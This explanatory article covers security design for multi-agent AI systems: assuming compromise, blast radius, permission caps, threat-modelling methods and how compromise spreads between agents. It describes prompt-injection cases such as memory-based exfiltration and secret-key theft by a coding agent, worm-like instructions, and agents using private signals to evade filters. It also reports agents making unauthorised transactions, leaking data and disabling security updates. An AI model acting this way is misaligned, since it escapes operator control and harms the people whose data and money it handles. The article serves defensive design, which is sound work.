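# Assuming compromise in multi-agent AI systems and limiting what each agent can do

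## What does it mean to assume that an agent is compromised?

Engineers who assume compromise design an AI system as if any of its agents might at some point act against the people who run it, and they limit in advance what each agent could do if that happened. An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as file access, email, payments or code execution. Many systems now run several agents that hand work to one another, so a problem in one can spread to the others. The approach comes from computer security, where engineers have built dependable systems out of untrusted parts for decades. It is compatible with the more familiar effort to make the model itself behave well, and people disagree mostly about which of the two should be the basis for claiming that a system is secure.

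### How agents and sub-agents work

An agent runs in a loop. The model reads its context, meaning all the text currently in front of it, and proposes an action. An execution layer, which is software outside the model, carries out the action and adds the result to the context for the next step. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, a proposal for limiting delegated authority, describes the model's proposed action as a tool call, which contains the name of an operation, such as reading a file or sending an email, and the details that the operation needs. Because the model produces only text, outside controls can be placed between that text and the real email or bank transfer that the execution layer would make from it.

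The sequence of calls depends on what the model reads along the way, including web pages, documents and tool results that strangers may have written.

In a multi-agent system, an orchestrator divides a task among sub-agents, which may pass parts of their work to other agents. Some systems can also create new sub-agents without a person asking for them, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies. Agents communicate mostly by passing text. An orchestrator's request enters the sub-agent's context, and the sub-agent's answer enters the orchestrator's, much as text from a web page would. Muruaga therefore classes messages from sub-agents as untrusted data, along with retrieved documents and tool outputs.

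### Two routes to compromise

An agent is compromised when its choices serve something other than its operator's purpose, whatever the cause. The cause can be hostile text the agent reads or its own training.

Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. It works because language models receive trusted instructions and untrusted data as a single stream of tokens (the word fragments a model processes), with no reliable mark to tell them apart. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia and five other organisations, compares this with SQL injection, an attack in which a visitor's input to a website ran as a database command. Database engineers dealt with that by keeping commands and data separate. Developers have tried to do the same for language models by marking off untrusted text, but persistent attackers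 have kept getting past the marks. Agents also can't ignore all new instructions, because they need to follow some of them, such as the description of how to use a tool.

One case from the same paper involved ChatGPT's Mac app. Instructions in an untrusted document or website got into the app's "Memories" feature, which stores a user's preferences, and from then on the app sent the user's conversations to an attacker's server. The app could contact any server, even when the user's request didn't call for it.

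Misalignment is a model's own tendency to pursue ends or use means that its developers and operators did not intend, and it does not require an attacker. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might switch off security updates to avoid reboots. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document published with the model in September, reports results from simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, where every task could still be completed safely. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol produced a misaligned outcome 18.8% of the time and Astra 3.4%. For unauthorised transactions, the rates were 38.0% and 6.8%. OpenAI designed these tests to be difficult, so the rates are not estimates of everyday behaviour, but they show that agents can overstep even when nobody has planted text to manipulate them.

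The cause of a compromise often makes little difference to someone setting limits on an agent. A block on outgoing payments stops both a misled agent and a misaligned one, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* defines its goal as preventing prohibited actions regardless of why an agent attempts them. The cause does affect how hard an agent might try to get around the limits. The paper therefore treats the model as a potential attacker of the controls themselves, which is close to the untrusted-model assumption in AI control, a field that plans for models deliberately working against their operators.

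### Reach, blast radius and the trusted computing base

The blast radius of a compromised agent is everything it can read, change or trigger before something outside it stops it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) analyses a database incident in which the blast radius included both the main data and the data needed to restore it. Jarmak adds that the blast radius follows from what an agent can actually do, and that a warning in its prompt doesn't remove any of those abilities.

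OpenAI's workplace tests partly support this. When OpenAI gave the models a written policy on when to stop and ask for approval, Sol's overall rate of misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0%. Astra's fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and its rate of leaking data did not fall (4.3% without the policy, 4.5% with it). A written rule can make an agent misuse a permission less often, but it doesn't remove the permission.

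An agent's blast radius consists of its direct reach, which is what it can do with its own permissions, and its indirect reach, which is what it can cause by influencing other agents. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe an invented company whose procurement agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and can now alter contracts and approve payments, which is direct reach. Other agents rely on the procurement agent's outputs without checking them, so its indirect reach includes anything they do because of a false output. The agencies call the procurement agent a "confused deputy", meaning a component with legitimate authority that is induced to use it for someone who lacks it. The audit logs look normal because every action ran under a trusted identity.

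The trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. If a company claims that no agent can pay out more than $1,000 without a person's approval, the trusted computing base includes the approval service and the gateway that blocks payments, but not the model. Muruaga puts the identity provider, the signed policy, the approval service, the audit store and the policy enforcement point on the trusted side. The policy enforcement point is the component outside the model that allows or blocks each action. An instruction such as "always ask before deleting" is not an enforcement point, because a model can ignore it. Engineers try to keep the trusted computing base small because a flaw in any part of it can make the security claim false.

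### From 1975 to the Five Eyes guidance

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described much of this in 1975, long before language models existed. Their paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for shared computers. One is least privilege, which means every program and every user should have only the permissions needed for the job. Saltzer and Schroeder valued it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error, so the principle doesn't depend on believing that a particular program is malicious. Another is complete mediation, which means the system checks every access to every object.

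Network security took longer to adopt the same attitude. For years, companies concentrated on keeping intruders outside a perimeter, and machines inside it largely trusted one another, so an intruder who got in had a great deal of freedom. In December 2010 Debora Plunkett, who then led the defensive side of the US National Security Agency (NSA), said publicly that the agency had to build its systems assuming that adversaries would get in. Security engineers call this "assume breach", and it became a foundation of zero trust, an architecture that checks every request and never grants access just because of where a request comes from.

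The NSA is also one of the six agencies behind the joint guidance on AI agents that New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) published on 1 May 2026. The agencies come from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. They conclude that organisations should "assume that agentic AI systems may behave unexpectedly" and put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. They also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

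This advice is milder than "assume breach" because unexpected behaviour includes plain mistakes, and because the agencies mean it to apply only until security practices and standards have matured. Muruaga goes further and assumes that some component will be compromised, so the only question left is how much damage it can do.

### The argument from permissions

The central argument for limiting agents is that an agent can be tricked into sending confidential documents outside the company only if it has a tool for doing so. The model only proposes actions, so if the execution layer has no way to send data out, nothing the model reads or writes can cause it to. Muruaga concludes that the consequences of prompt injection depend on what the agent is authorised to do, and not solely on how well the model resists. This conclusion still holds when the model is replaced, whereas a measured resistance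 rate applies only to the model that was tested.

It does depend on closing every way data can leave, including those nobody has recognized. In another case from *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, text hidden in a code file led Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to read secret keys on a developer's machine and send them to an attacker. Claude Code required a person's approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it exempted one that could also send data out. So the agent had permission to send the keys, though nobody had meant to grant it. The paper covers eleven real attacks, and its researchers judge that all eleven involved information flowing where a sound policy would have forbidden it. They chose the cases as illustrations, so the count doesn't show how common such attacks are.

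Compromise is harder to contain when an agent needs a dangerous permission to do its job, as an email assistant needs permission to send email. Muruaga accepts that limits on authority cannot stop a compromised agent from choosing badly among the actions it is allowed to take. The right permissions are also harder to work out for an agent than for a phone app, which has a fixed purpose, because an agent's task can change mid-conversation.

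### The case for resistance, and its 2026 numbers

Permissions cannot stop a compromised agent from misusing the authority it legitimately holds, but making the model more resistant to prompt injection helps reduce that risk. OpenAI describes alignment as "the primary lever" for preventing misaligned behaviour, with monitoring as a further layer. It also trains its models on prompt injection attacks from an automated attacker called GPT-Red.

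This work has made models better at resisting prompt injection. In August 2025 the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A year later, in OpenAI's internal tests of injection through third-party content, Astra withstood 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor.

The security firm Gray Swan provides an outside measure and also runs public competitions in attacking agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government AI institutes, reported on one of these competitions. Anthropic also tested its Claude Opus 5 for vulnerability to prompt injection, and The Decoder reported the results from the model's system card in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

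| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios, model alone | 3.7% | The Decoder |
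| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios, with added safeguards | 0% | The Decoder |

The two companies may not have used the same set of attacks, so it is safer to compare models from the same company. The zero in the last row, the best figure in the table, depends partly on a scanner that checks incoming data for hidden instructions and a second layer that blocks dangerous actions before they run. These are the kind of outside controls that the permissions argument recommends.

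### Why a low rate still leaves a worst case

Attackers can try repeatedly, and if each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At Astra's internal failure rate of 0.21%, the formula gives about an 88% chance that at least one of a thousand such attacks succeeds. Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overstate the risk. When Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026 that has since been superseded, operated a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, a breach would be almost certain well before the 200th. VentureBeat reported a measured rate of 78.6% by that point, which is lower than the formula predicts but still far above the single-attempt rate. With safeguards, the rate was 57.1%.

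Attack success rates also vary with the setting. The same Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. VentureBeat reports that attackers succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of single attempts on coding tasks and in about 31% of browser tests before safeguards were applied. A company deploying a browser agent can therefore learn little about its risk from the coding figure.

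Even a failure rate measured in the right setting only predicts how often an agent will fail. The harm from each failure depends on what the agent can reach. A one-in-a-thousand failure is a nuisance in an agent that drafts replies but could be ruinous in one that runs payroll. A company can make failures rarer by improving the agent's resistance, and limit the damage by tightening its permissions. When a loss would be irreversible, an average over many harmless days is a poor measure of the risk.

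### A premise for design

Assuming that an agent is compromised does not require believing that it is hostile. An operating system treats every program as untrusted, although most programs do nothing wrong. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies the same approach to models, with a threat model that "neither assumes nor excludes" misalignment. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic judges it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice. It separately assesses whether its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if the models did have such misalignment, and considers this only "somewhat likely".

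The assumption of compromise also can't extend to every part of a system, because a design can't guarantee anything if all its parts have failed. Muruaga starts by assuming that an attacker fully controls one sub-agent, tool server or orchestrator, but that the components that enforce the policy still work.

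## How do architects list the worst each agent could do?

Architects use threat modelling to list the worst each agent could do, going through the design and writing down what could go wrong. They start with an inventory and mark the boundaries where trust changes. They then replace each agent on paper with an adversary that holds the same permissions, record what that adversary could do, and set a cap on the damage. Finally, they repeat the exercise for groups of agents that might fail together. Security organisations have published several methods that help with parts of this work, but there is little evidence that using any of them reveals more threats than a careful engineer would find unaided.

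### Inventory and trust boundaries

The inventory covers every agent and its credentials, tools, memory and message channels. Credentials are the keys and tokens that an agent presents to other software, and they determine what it can do, regardless of its assigned role. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. The inventory includes memory because a false entry can affect an agent's behavior long after the message that created it. Message channels include shared places, such as a mailbox or a database, where one agent can leave text that another reads later.

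Each entry should also record how much human oversight the agent has. *Templates* lists three levels: a person approves every action, a person can step in while the agent works, or the agent works without oversight. It is part of an unofficial playbook that builds on guidance from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software weaknesses.

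Architects also need to know when the system checks each permission, because a list of permissions alone would not show that an agent relies on old decisions. In a hypothetical example from the Five Eyes agencies, a company connects a third-party scheduling component to its customer-support agent and grants it broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component. Because the agent keeps relying on permission decisions it stored earlier, the attacker can use account functions that should need a fresh check each time, and then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

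Inventories go out of date, especially where agents create sub-agents. The agencies advise keeping a registry of approved agents, regularly comparing it with the agents that are running, and denying access to any agent that isn't in it.

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust, such as where strangers' email enters. Architects mark each boundary and note what checks the data there. Because agents treat one another's messages much like any other text, every two agents that communicate have a boundary between them.

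Some boundaries also mark where the company's control ends. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent, shared environments in which several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. An architect can inventory everything only in the first. In the other two, the architect can list the messages that arrive from other people's agents, and should assume that an adversary might have written any of them.

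### Putting an adversary in each agent's place

The architect now imagines replacing one agent with an adversary that has exactly the same permissions. In its 2026 advice on threat modelling for AI applications, Microsoft recommends considering accidents as well as deliberate attacks. Imagining an adversary covers much of both, because an agent that makes an honest mistake has only the permissions the adversary would have.

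For each agent, the architect records what it can reach directly, what it can reach indirectly, how reversible its actions are and how long detection would take. The architect can find an agent's direct reach from a permission graph, a diagram in which lines connect each agent to the resources it may use. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in agent systems, describes methods that define the scope of an attack as every resource the agent can reach by following those lines.

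The list also has to include what an agent could do by sending messages to other agents. If one agent can send text to another, the architect assumes that the first can get the second to do anything the second's permissions allow. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a phone where one agent reads text messages and another manages the settings. A stranger's message can lead the first agent to pass on a request to uninstall an app, which only the settings agent has permission to do.

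The assumption is pessimistic, since the second agent will often refuse, but in the worst case an architect can count only on a check outside the models. In one test in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026), the attack compromised a validating agent's judgment every time, yet an authorisation check prevented every unsafe action. The architect should therefore keep a line on the graph until something other than a model can block it.

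Reversibility means whether the company could undo the action, and at what cost. The company can recover a deleted database only if the backup is outside the adversary's reach, and in the incident Jarmak analysed, it was not. The Five Eyes agencies advise classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. An architect who assumes compromise already treats a takeover as certain, so likelihood is useful mainly for deciding which problem to fix first.

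Time to detection matters because an agent can repeat an action. Architects should measure the time until a person or system stops the agent, since an alert doesn't limit the damage if nobody reads it. This measurement also shouldn't depend on the agent's own reports, because an adversary who has compromised the agent would be writing them.

### A worked example: paying invoices

Suppose a company uses four agents to pay its suppliers. The Reader opens incoming email and extracts the invoices. The Matcher compares each invoice with the company's purchase orders and passes the matches on. The Payer can send up to $5,000 per payment, and its payment tool accepts 60 calls a minute. The Notifier emails suppliers to tell them they have been paid. An accountant checks the bank statement once a day, so a false payment could go unnoticed for 24 hours.

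| Agent | Direct reach | Indirect reach | Can the company undo it? | Time to detection | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | All incoming email; no payments | Everything the Payer can pay, through the Matcher | Payments, rarely | 24 hours | The Payer's cap |
| Matcher | Reads purchase orders and marks them as matched; no payments | Everything the Payer can pay | Marks, yes; payments, rarely | 24 hours | The Payer's cap |
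| Payer | $432 million in 24 hours on paper; in practice, the account balance | False payment notices, through the Notifier | Payments, rarely | 24 hours | $20,000 in any 24 hours |
| Notifier | Email to any address | Everything the Payer can pay, if it can email the Reader's inbox | Sent email, no | When a recipient complains | Suppliers on file only; 200 emails a day |

At 60 calls a minute and $5,000 a payment, the Payer could make 86,400 payments in 24 hours, totaling $432 million. Few companies keep that much in the account they pay suppliers from, so the account balance is the only effective limit on the loss. At $300,000 a minute, the Payer would empty an account holding $1.2 million in four minutes. The $5,000 cap limits a single mistaken payment and the call limit keeps the payment service from being overloaded, but neither restricts the total.

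The Reader reads strangers' email, which makes it the easiest agent to compromise by prompt injection. It has no payment tool, but its output goes to the Matcher, whose output goes to the Payer. If the Matcher accepts a false invoice and the Payer acts on the match, a compromised Reader can cause payments up to the Payer's full cap. Architects who reviewed only permissions would miss this risk and rate the Reader as fairly harmless.

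The Notifier is last in the chain, and no arrow in the design leads from it back to the other agents. But it can email any address, including the one whose mail the Reader opens. This means it can send the Reader messages through the company's own mail system, a channel the design doesn't show. Architects can close this channel by letting the Notifier email only suppliers on file, provided the company's own address isn't on that list.

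An architect can also shrink the Reader's indirect reach by changing what the Payer needs before it can pay. Suppose ordinary code, outside any model, releases a payment only when an open purchase order exists for that amount, and takes the bank details from the company's supplier records, not from the email. A compromised Reader could then cause early or mistaken payments to real suppliers, up to the value of the open orders. The company could probably recover most of that money. The supplier records and purchase orders would become part of the trusted computing base, so none of the four agents should have permission to edit the details the code relies on.

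### Setting the cap

The cap is based on how much the company could bear to lose before anyone notices, say $20,000 a day. If the count resets at midnight, a compromised Payer could send $20,000 just before midnight and another $20,000 just after. A rolling cap adds up the payments from the previous 24 hours each time a new request arrives, so it allows only $20,000 in any 24-hour period.

The worst-case loss depends on both the cap and the time to detection. If the accountant is away and nobody looks at the bank statement for three days, the rolling cap allows $60,000 and the calendar-day cap allows $80,000.

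Muruaga extends the idea to resources other than money. The company gives each resource a number from 0 to 1 for how much damage its misuse could do, and gives each agent a ceiling. An agent can use a resource only if its permissions include it and the resource's number is no larger than the part of the budget that remains:

remaining budget = ceiling − amount already used

A Payer that has spent $17,000 of its $20,000 budget could still make a $3,000 payment but not a $5,000 one. The software that enforces the budget has to update it in one indivisible step before each action runs. Otherwise, several requests arriving together could each count the same unspent money. Budgets also have to hold when agents delegate work.

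Caps on quantity work badly for secrets because one email can carry a whole customer list, so the architect usually has to remove the channel or require a person's approval. Irreversible payments also need limits that apply beforehand. *Case Studies*, from the same unofficial playbook, describes agents that trade on a blockchain, where nobody can reverse a completed transaction, and concludes that they need hard spending limits and circuit breakers, which halt activity automatically. Its cases are plausible scenarios, not real incidents, but the reasoning applies to any payment that the company can't recall.

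A cap also stops legitimate work. If the company normally pays $60,000 of invoices a day, a $20,000 cap would send most of them to a person for approval.

### Repeating the exercise for groups

A table with one row per agent can understate the damage when several agents fail at once. Suppose the company adds a second Payer for foreign suppliers, with its own rolling cap of $20,000. Each Payer's row still lists $20,000, but together they can send $40,000. A single cap on the shared bank account would limit their combined payments.

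Architects also need to examine approvals by other agents, because several approvals protect little more than one does if a single cause can produce them all. If a large payment needs approval from two agents that never exchange messages, compromising one of them isn't enough to release it. But if both read the same invoice, hidden text in it could mislead both. The Five Eyes agencies recommend approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and a person's approval as well when the stakes are high.

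Checking every group of agents quickly becomes impossible, since twenty agents form more than a million groups of two or more. Architects have to choose the plausible groups, and the best guide is what the agents have in common. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in multi-agent systems, lists shared models, prompts and sources of evidence among the reasons agents may agree without having reached their conclusions independently. A shared credential or memory store is another good reason to treat agents as a group. The survey also covers attacks in which each input looks acceptable by itself but the combination is unsafe, so reviewing one input or one agent at a time would miss them.

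### STRIDE and the problem of steering

The published methods help most when the architect is imagining an adversary. They give reviewers a list of things to consider, so the result depends less on one person's imagination.

STRIDE is the oldest of these methods. Microsoft engineers devised it in the late 1990s and named it after six kinds of threat: spoofing an identity, tampering with data, repudiation (denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The analyst draws a diagram of how data flows through the system and looks for these threats in it. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) describes going through the diagram either one element at a time or one interaction at a time. The second approach suits agents better, because they gain indirect reach through their interactions.

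In the invoice system, STRIDE would help an analyst find a forged supplier address or a leaked purchase order. It would help less with the Reader's influence over the Payer. The Payer can make a bad decision because of what it reads, even if nobody has broken into an account and every message follows a path the designers intended. An analyst could call this elevation of privilege, but STRIDE gives no particular reason to look for it. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) likewise says that STRIDE is useful for breadth but doesn't describe in enough detail the attacks that steer an agent's decisions. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) adds that STRIDE and similar frameworks can't follow a threat through an agent's memory, planning and use of tools.

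### MAESTRO and the OWASP documents

Ken Huang designed MAESTRO to fill this gap. His *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (2025), published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, divides an agent system into seven layers: the underlying model, the data it uses, the framework that runs the agents, the infrastructure, evaluation and monitoring, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents and users. OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (April 2025) applies OWASP's existing list of agent threats to multi-agent systems, with case studies that use these layers. According to *Overview*, another page of the unofficial playbook, the layers complement the list of threats and don't replace it.

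MAESTRO's main strength is tracing a problem from one layer to the next. *Cross-Layer Threat Scenarios* expands an OWASP case about an agent that approves expense claims. With no attacker involved, the model invents a rule that claims under $1,000 need no receipt, although the real policy requires one for anything over $25. The system stores the invented rule, a later search retrieves it as company policy, and the agent approves a $950 claim without a receipt. Someone reviewing only the model would note that models sometimes make things up. Someone reviewing only the data would protect the policy documents from outside tampering, and someone reviewing only the tools would see a correct call to the approval tool. Only a reviewer who follows the false rule from the model to the approval would see the loss.

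The layers are less useful for working out which agent can influence which. All four agents in the invoice system use a model, data and a framework, so an analyst could go through every layer without tracing the path from the Reader to the Payer. The playbook also ranks threats by severity multiplied by likelihood. This is a reasonable way to order repairs, but it can put a rare but ruinous failure far down the list, and the company can't tell from a score how much money a compromised Payer could send.

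Companies that cite the playbook should also check where each threat comes from. According to its *Changelog* (2026), threats 1 to 15 follow OWASP's list, while 16 to 47 are the project's additions and may not match later OWASP numbering.

A different criticism of the OWASP guide is that it lists too few threats. In *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) propose 17 more classes of threat, ten of which they judge to be missing from the guide and seven only partly covered. Reviewing one agent at a time would miss several of them. An agent meant only to check work may inherit permission to carry it out. An attacker may split a harmful task among agents that each behave acceptably. Agents may also develop private signals that get past a filter, or attack one another because their goals conflict. Defences can create a threat too,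 since software that rewrites messages to prevent secret coordination can remove details that the receiving agent needed.

The proposal is most useful for choosing which groups to examine. Its list mixes security failures with quality problems, such as agents that learn to score well on a test without doing the task. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt support the proposal with research and invented scenarios, but don't test whether analysts who use the longer list find more problems.

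OWASP published a shorter list for a wider audience in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduce its ten categories:

- hijacking of an agent's goal
- misuse of tools
- abuse of identity and privilege
- weaknesses in the supply chain
- unexpected code execution
- poisoning of memory and context
- insecure communication between agents
- cascading failures
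- exploitation of people's trust in agents
- rogue agents

Their announcement cites a real incident or attack for six of the ten categories. It cites none for insecure communication between agents or for cascading failures, the two categories closest to indirect reach, so the list was based on less evidence from real cases there than for single agents.

The categories also overlap. In the example, a false invoice that leads to a payment would involve a hijacked goal, unsafe communication between agents and misuse of a tool. The overlap does little harm in a list meant to raise awareness, but it makes the list a poor measure of blast radius. Two companies could check off the same ten categories even if one could lose $20,000 and the other its whole bank balance.

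### The five risk categories of the Five Eyes agencies

The Five Eyes agencies sort agent risks into five categories: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world. Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out which part of the system caused an action.

The agencies list their example of a procurement agent with too much access under privilege, but it also fits other categories. Other agents use its outputs without questioning them, which is a structural problem, and the audit logs look normal, which is an accountability problem. An architect who filed the case under privilege alone might reduce the agent's permissions and leave the other two problems in place. The agencies warn that these risks can interact in unpredictable ways.

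The categories don't provide a procedure, so the agencies refer readers to OWASP and to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, for one. They warn, however, that existing frameworks may miss attacks specific to agents. They consider traditional analysis of separate components "insufficient" and recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

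STPA reverses the procedure above. The analyst starts with a loss the organisation wants to prevent and works back to the commands that could cause it, including commands that are harmless in other circumstances. For the invoice company, the loss is money sent to someone it doesn't owe. The analyst asks when a payment command would be unsafe and what the Payer would need to know to recognise an unsafe one. Those questions lead the analyst to the Matcher and the Reader. STPA is therefore good at finding agents that could indirectly cause a loss the company has already thought of. Starting from each agent's permissions is more likely to reveal a loss nobody had considered, such as one caused by the Notifier's ability to email anyone.

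### Do these methods find more threats?

In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) made one of the few direct comparisons of these methods on a system of agents. They examined the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's set of rules for agents that shop and pay on a user's behalf, and used MAESTRO to catalogue 48 threats. They then ran STRIDE-GPT, a program that uses a language model to carry out a STRIDE analysis, once for each of five ways of deploying the protocol.

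STRIDE-GPT produced 124 threat descriptions. They fully covered 19 of the 48 threats in the catalogue, partly covered 13 and missed 16. None described a threat that the catalogue lacked. Two outside reviewers with security experience examined the 16 missed threats and, after settling one disagreement, accepted all of them as valid and distinct.

STRIDE-GPT missed only one of nine threats in which someone falsely appears to have authorised a payment, which are close to STRIDE's spoofing category. But it missed four of ten in which a transaction's content or meaning differs from what the user intended, and four of seven that involve inadequate records. The numbers are small, but they fit the criticism that STRIDE handles identity better than it handles the steering of an agent's decisions.

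The results don't show that MAESTRO finds more of the threats that exist. Aviv and colleagues wrote the catalogue themselves, so the test measured how much of their list STRIDE-GPT could reproduce, and a threat that both methods missed would not appear in the results. A language model did the STRIDE analysis once per deployment, and another run might have given different results. The researchers also gave STRIDE-GPT the protocol descriptions they had used for the catalogue, which may have increased the overlap. Nobody reviewed the protocol without a method, so the study can't show what either method adds.

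Experiments with people have the same gap, and they involve ordinary software rather than agents. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), two teams of car industry experts analysed a system, one using STRIDE and the other using eSTRIDE, a variant that focuses on the most serious risks. The STRIDE team listed 27 threats and the eSTRIDE team listed 13. But 15 of the STRIDE team's threats lacked enough detail to judge, leaving it with 12 correct threats to the eSTRIDE team's 13. The eSTRIDE team also found eight high-priority threats, while the STRIDE team found four. Because only one team used each method, the difference could come from the people, but the study is still a good reason not to judge a method by how many threats it lists.

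Other experiments found smaller differences. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat* (2024) summarises a comparison in which teams that used STRIDE by interaction did better than teams that used it by element, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The 2022 replication of that comparison didn't count the threats that teams missed, so it couldn't measure how complete their lists were. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) describes two studies of a visual method and a textual one. The original study found the visual method more effective, but the replication found the two equivalent.

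These experiments compare one method with another, and none includes a group that reviewed the same design without a method. Practitioners in one study agreed that threat analysis leads to a more secure product, but that is an opinion about threat analysis in general. An organisation that chooses MAESTRO over STRIDE, or either over an experienced engineer working from a diagram, is relying mostly on how plausible the method seems.

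The lack of evidence matters less for the cap than for the list of threats. A rolling $20,000 limit works even against an attack nobody thought of, as long as every payment goes through the component that enforces it. The limit fails if the inventory missed another way to pay, much as Claude Code's approval rule failed because one command was exempt.

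## How far does a compromise spread from one agent to another?

A compromise can spread to any agent that acts on what a compromised agent writes. How far it spreads depends on how many agents read each output, how often they act on it, and whether anything outside the models stops them. In *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a self-copying instruction passed through up to five agents in a row, the most the test allowed. Isolating the agents' files stopped the spread altogether. Harm can also spread through agents that are all working properly, and isolation does much less to stop it.

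### Four channels

A compromise spreads most directly through messages, since one agent's text can carry a prompt injection to another. In their survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out that agents can also forward messages, summarise them or save them to shared memory. One bad message may therefore reach agents that never dealt with its sender.

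Shared memory prolongs the effects of a compromise. If the Reader and the Matcher in the invoice system kept common notes on suppliers, a false note written by a compromised Reader could still mislead the Matcher after someone replaced the Reader.

Persistent configuration is a set of standing instructions that an agent loads whenever it starts. If a stranger's message can get an agent to change this configuration, restarting the agent doesn't remove the hostile instruction, because the agent loads it again along with its operator's instructions.

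The last channel is ordinary output, as when a false invoice from the Reader leads to a payment. The Matcher and the Payer each do their job correctly with the information they have, and neither has been hijacked. Training a model to resist prompt injection does little here, because the output contains no instruction for the model to resist.

Any of these channels can exist without anyone intending it. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 publicly documented ways of running agent tests, many of which run several agents side by side on separate tasks. In one, two containers (closed-off compartments for running software) could exchange data over a network that both had joined by default. Turning off the receiving container's network access closed the path.

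### A simple model of spread

Suppose each compromised agent reaches *k* others, and each of those becomes compromised with probability *q* and starts reaching others in turn. One compromised agent then compromises *kq* others on average, so spread tends to grow when *kq* exceeds 1. If *k* is 5 and *q* is 0.3, *kq* is 1.5, and each round of spread is on average 1.5 times as large as the last. If *k* is 3 instead, *kq* is 0.9, and the rounds shrink on average.

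A compromise can still reach many agents in a system below that threshold. At 0.9, the expected total, counting the first agent, is 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 compromised agents, which is more than the whole invoice system contains. Above the threshold, the spread sometimes dies out by itself. With *k* at 5 and *q* at 0.3, it does so about 32% of the time, because the first few agents happen to resist.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), a study of AI agents that trade shares, applies the same model to published rates of successful prompt injection. It treats these rates as upper estimates of *q*, since an agent must also pass the instruction on. The most resistant model in the benchmark it used, Claude Opus 4.6, followed 10.7% of injections. At that rate, ten readers per message would bring *kq* to 1.07. Making a model twice as resistant does not lower *kq* if the designer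 also doubles the number of agents that read each message. A forum where every agent reads every post is especially risky.

An agent's behaviour on normal tasks is a poor guide to *q*. Wu and colleagues tested agents using four models in 20 scenarios. The agents did harm 0–5% of the time on normal tasks, but 40–95% of the time when they took over work that was already heading towards a prohibited action. They were also 5 to 45 percentage points more likely to continue such work than to obey a direct request for the same harm. The researchers used a modified model to write the unsafe work and inserted it themselves, so the test measured whether agents would continue it, not whether they would pass it on.

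The model simplifies by assuming that every agent has the same *k* and *q*, that each attempt is independent, that no agent recovers, and that there are always more agents to reach. In a small team, an attack quickly runs out of new agents to reach. Agents that run on the same underlying model are likely to have the same weaknesses, so an attack that works on the first is more likely to work on the rest.

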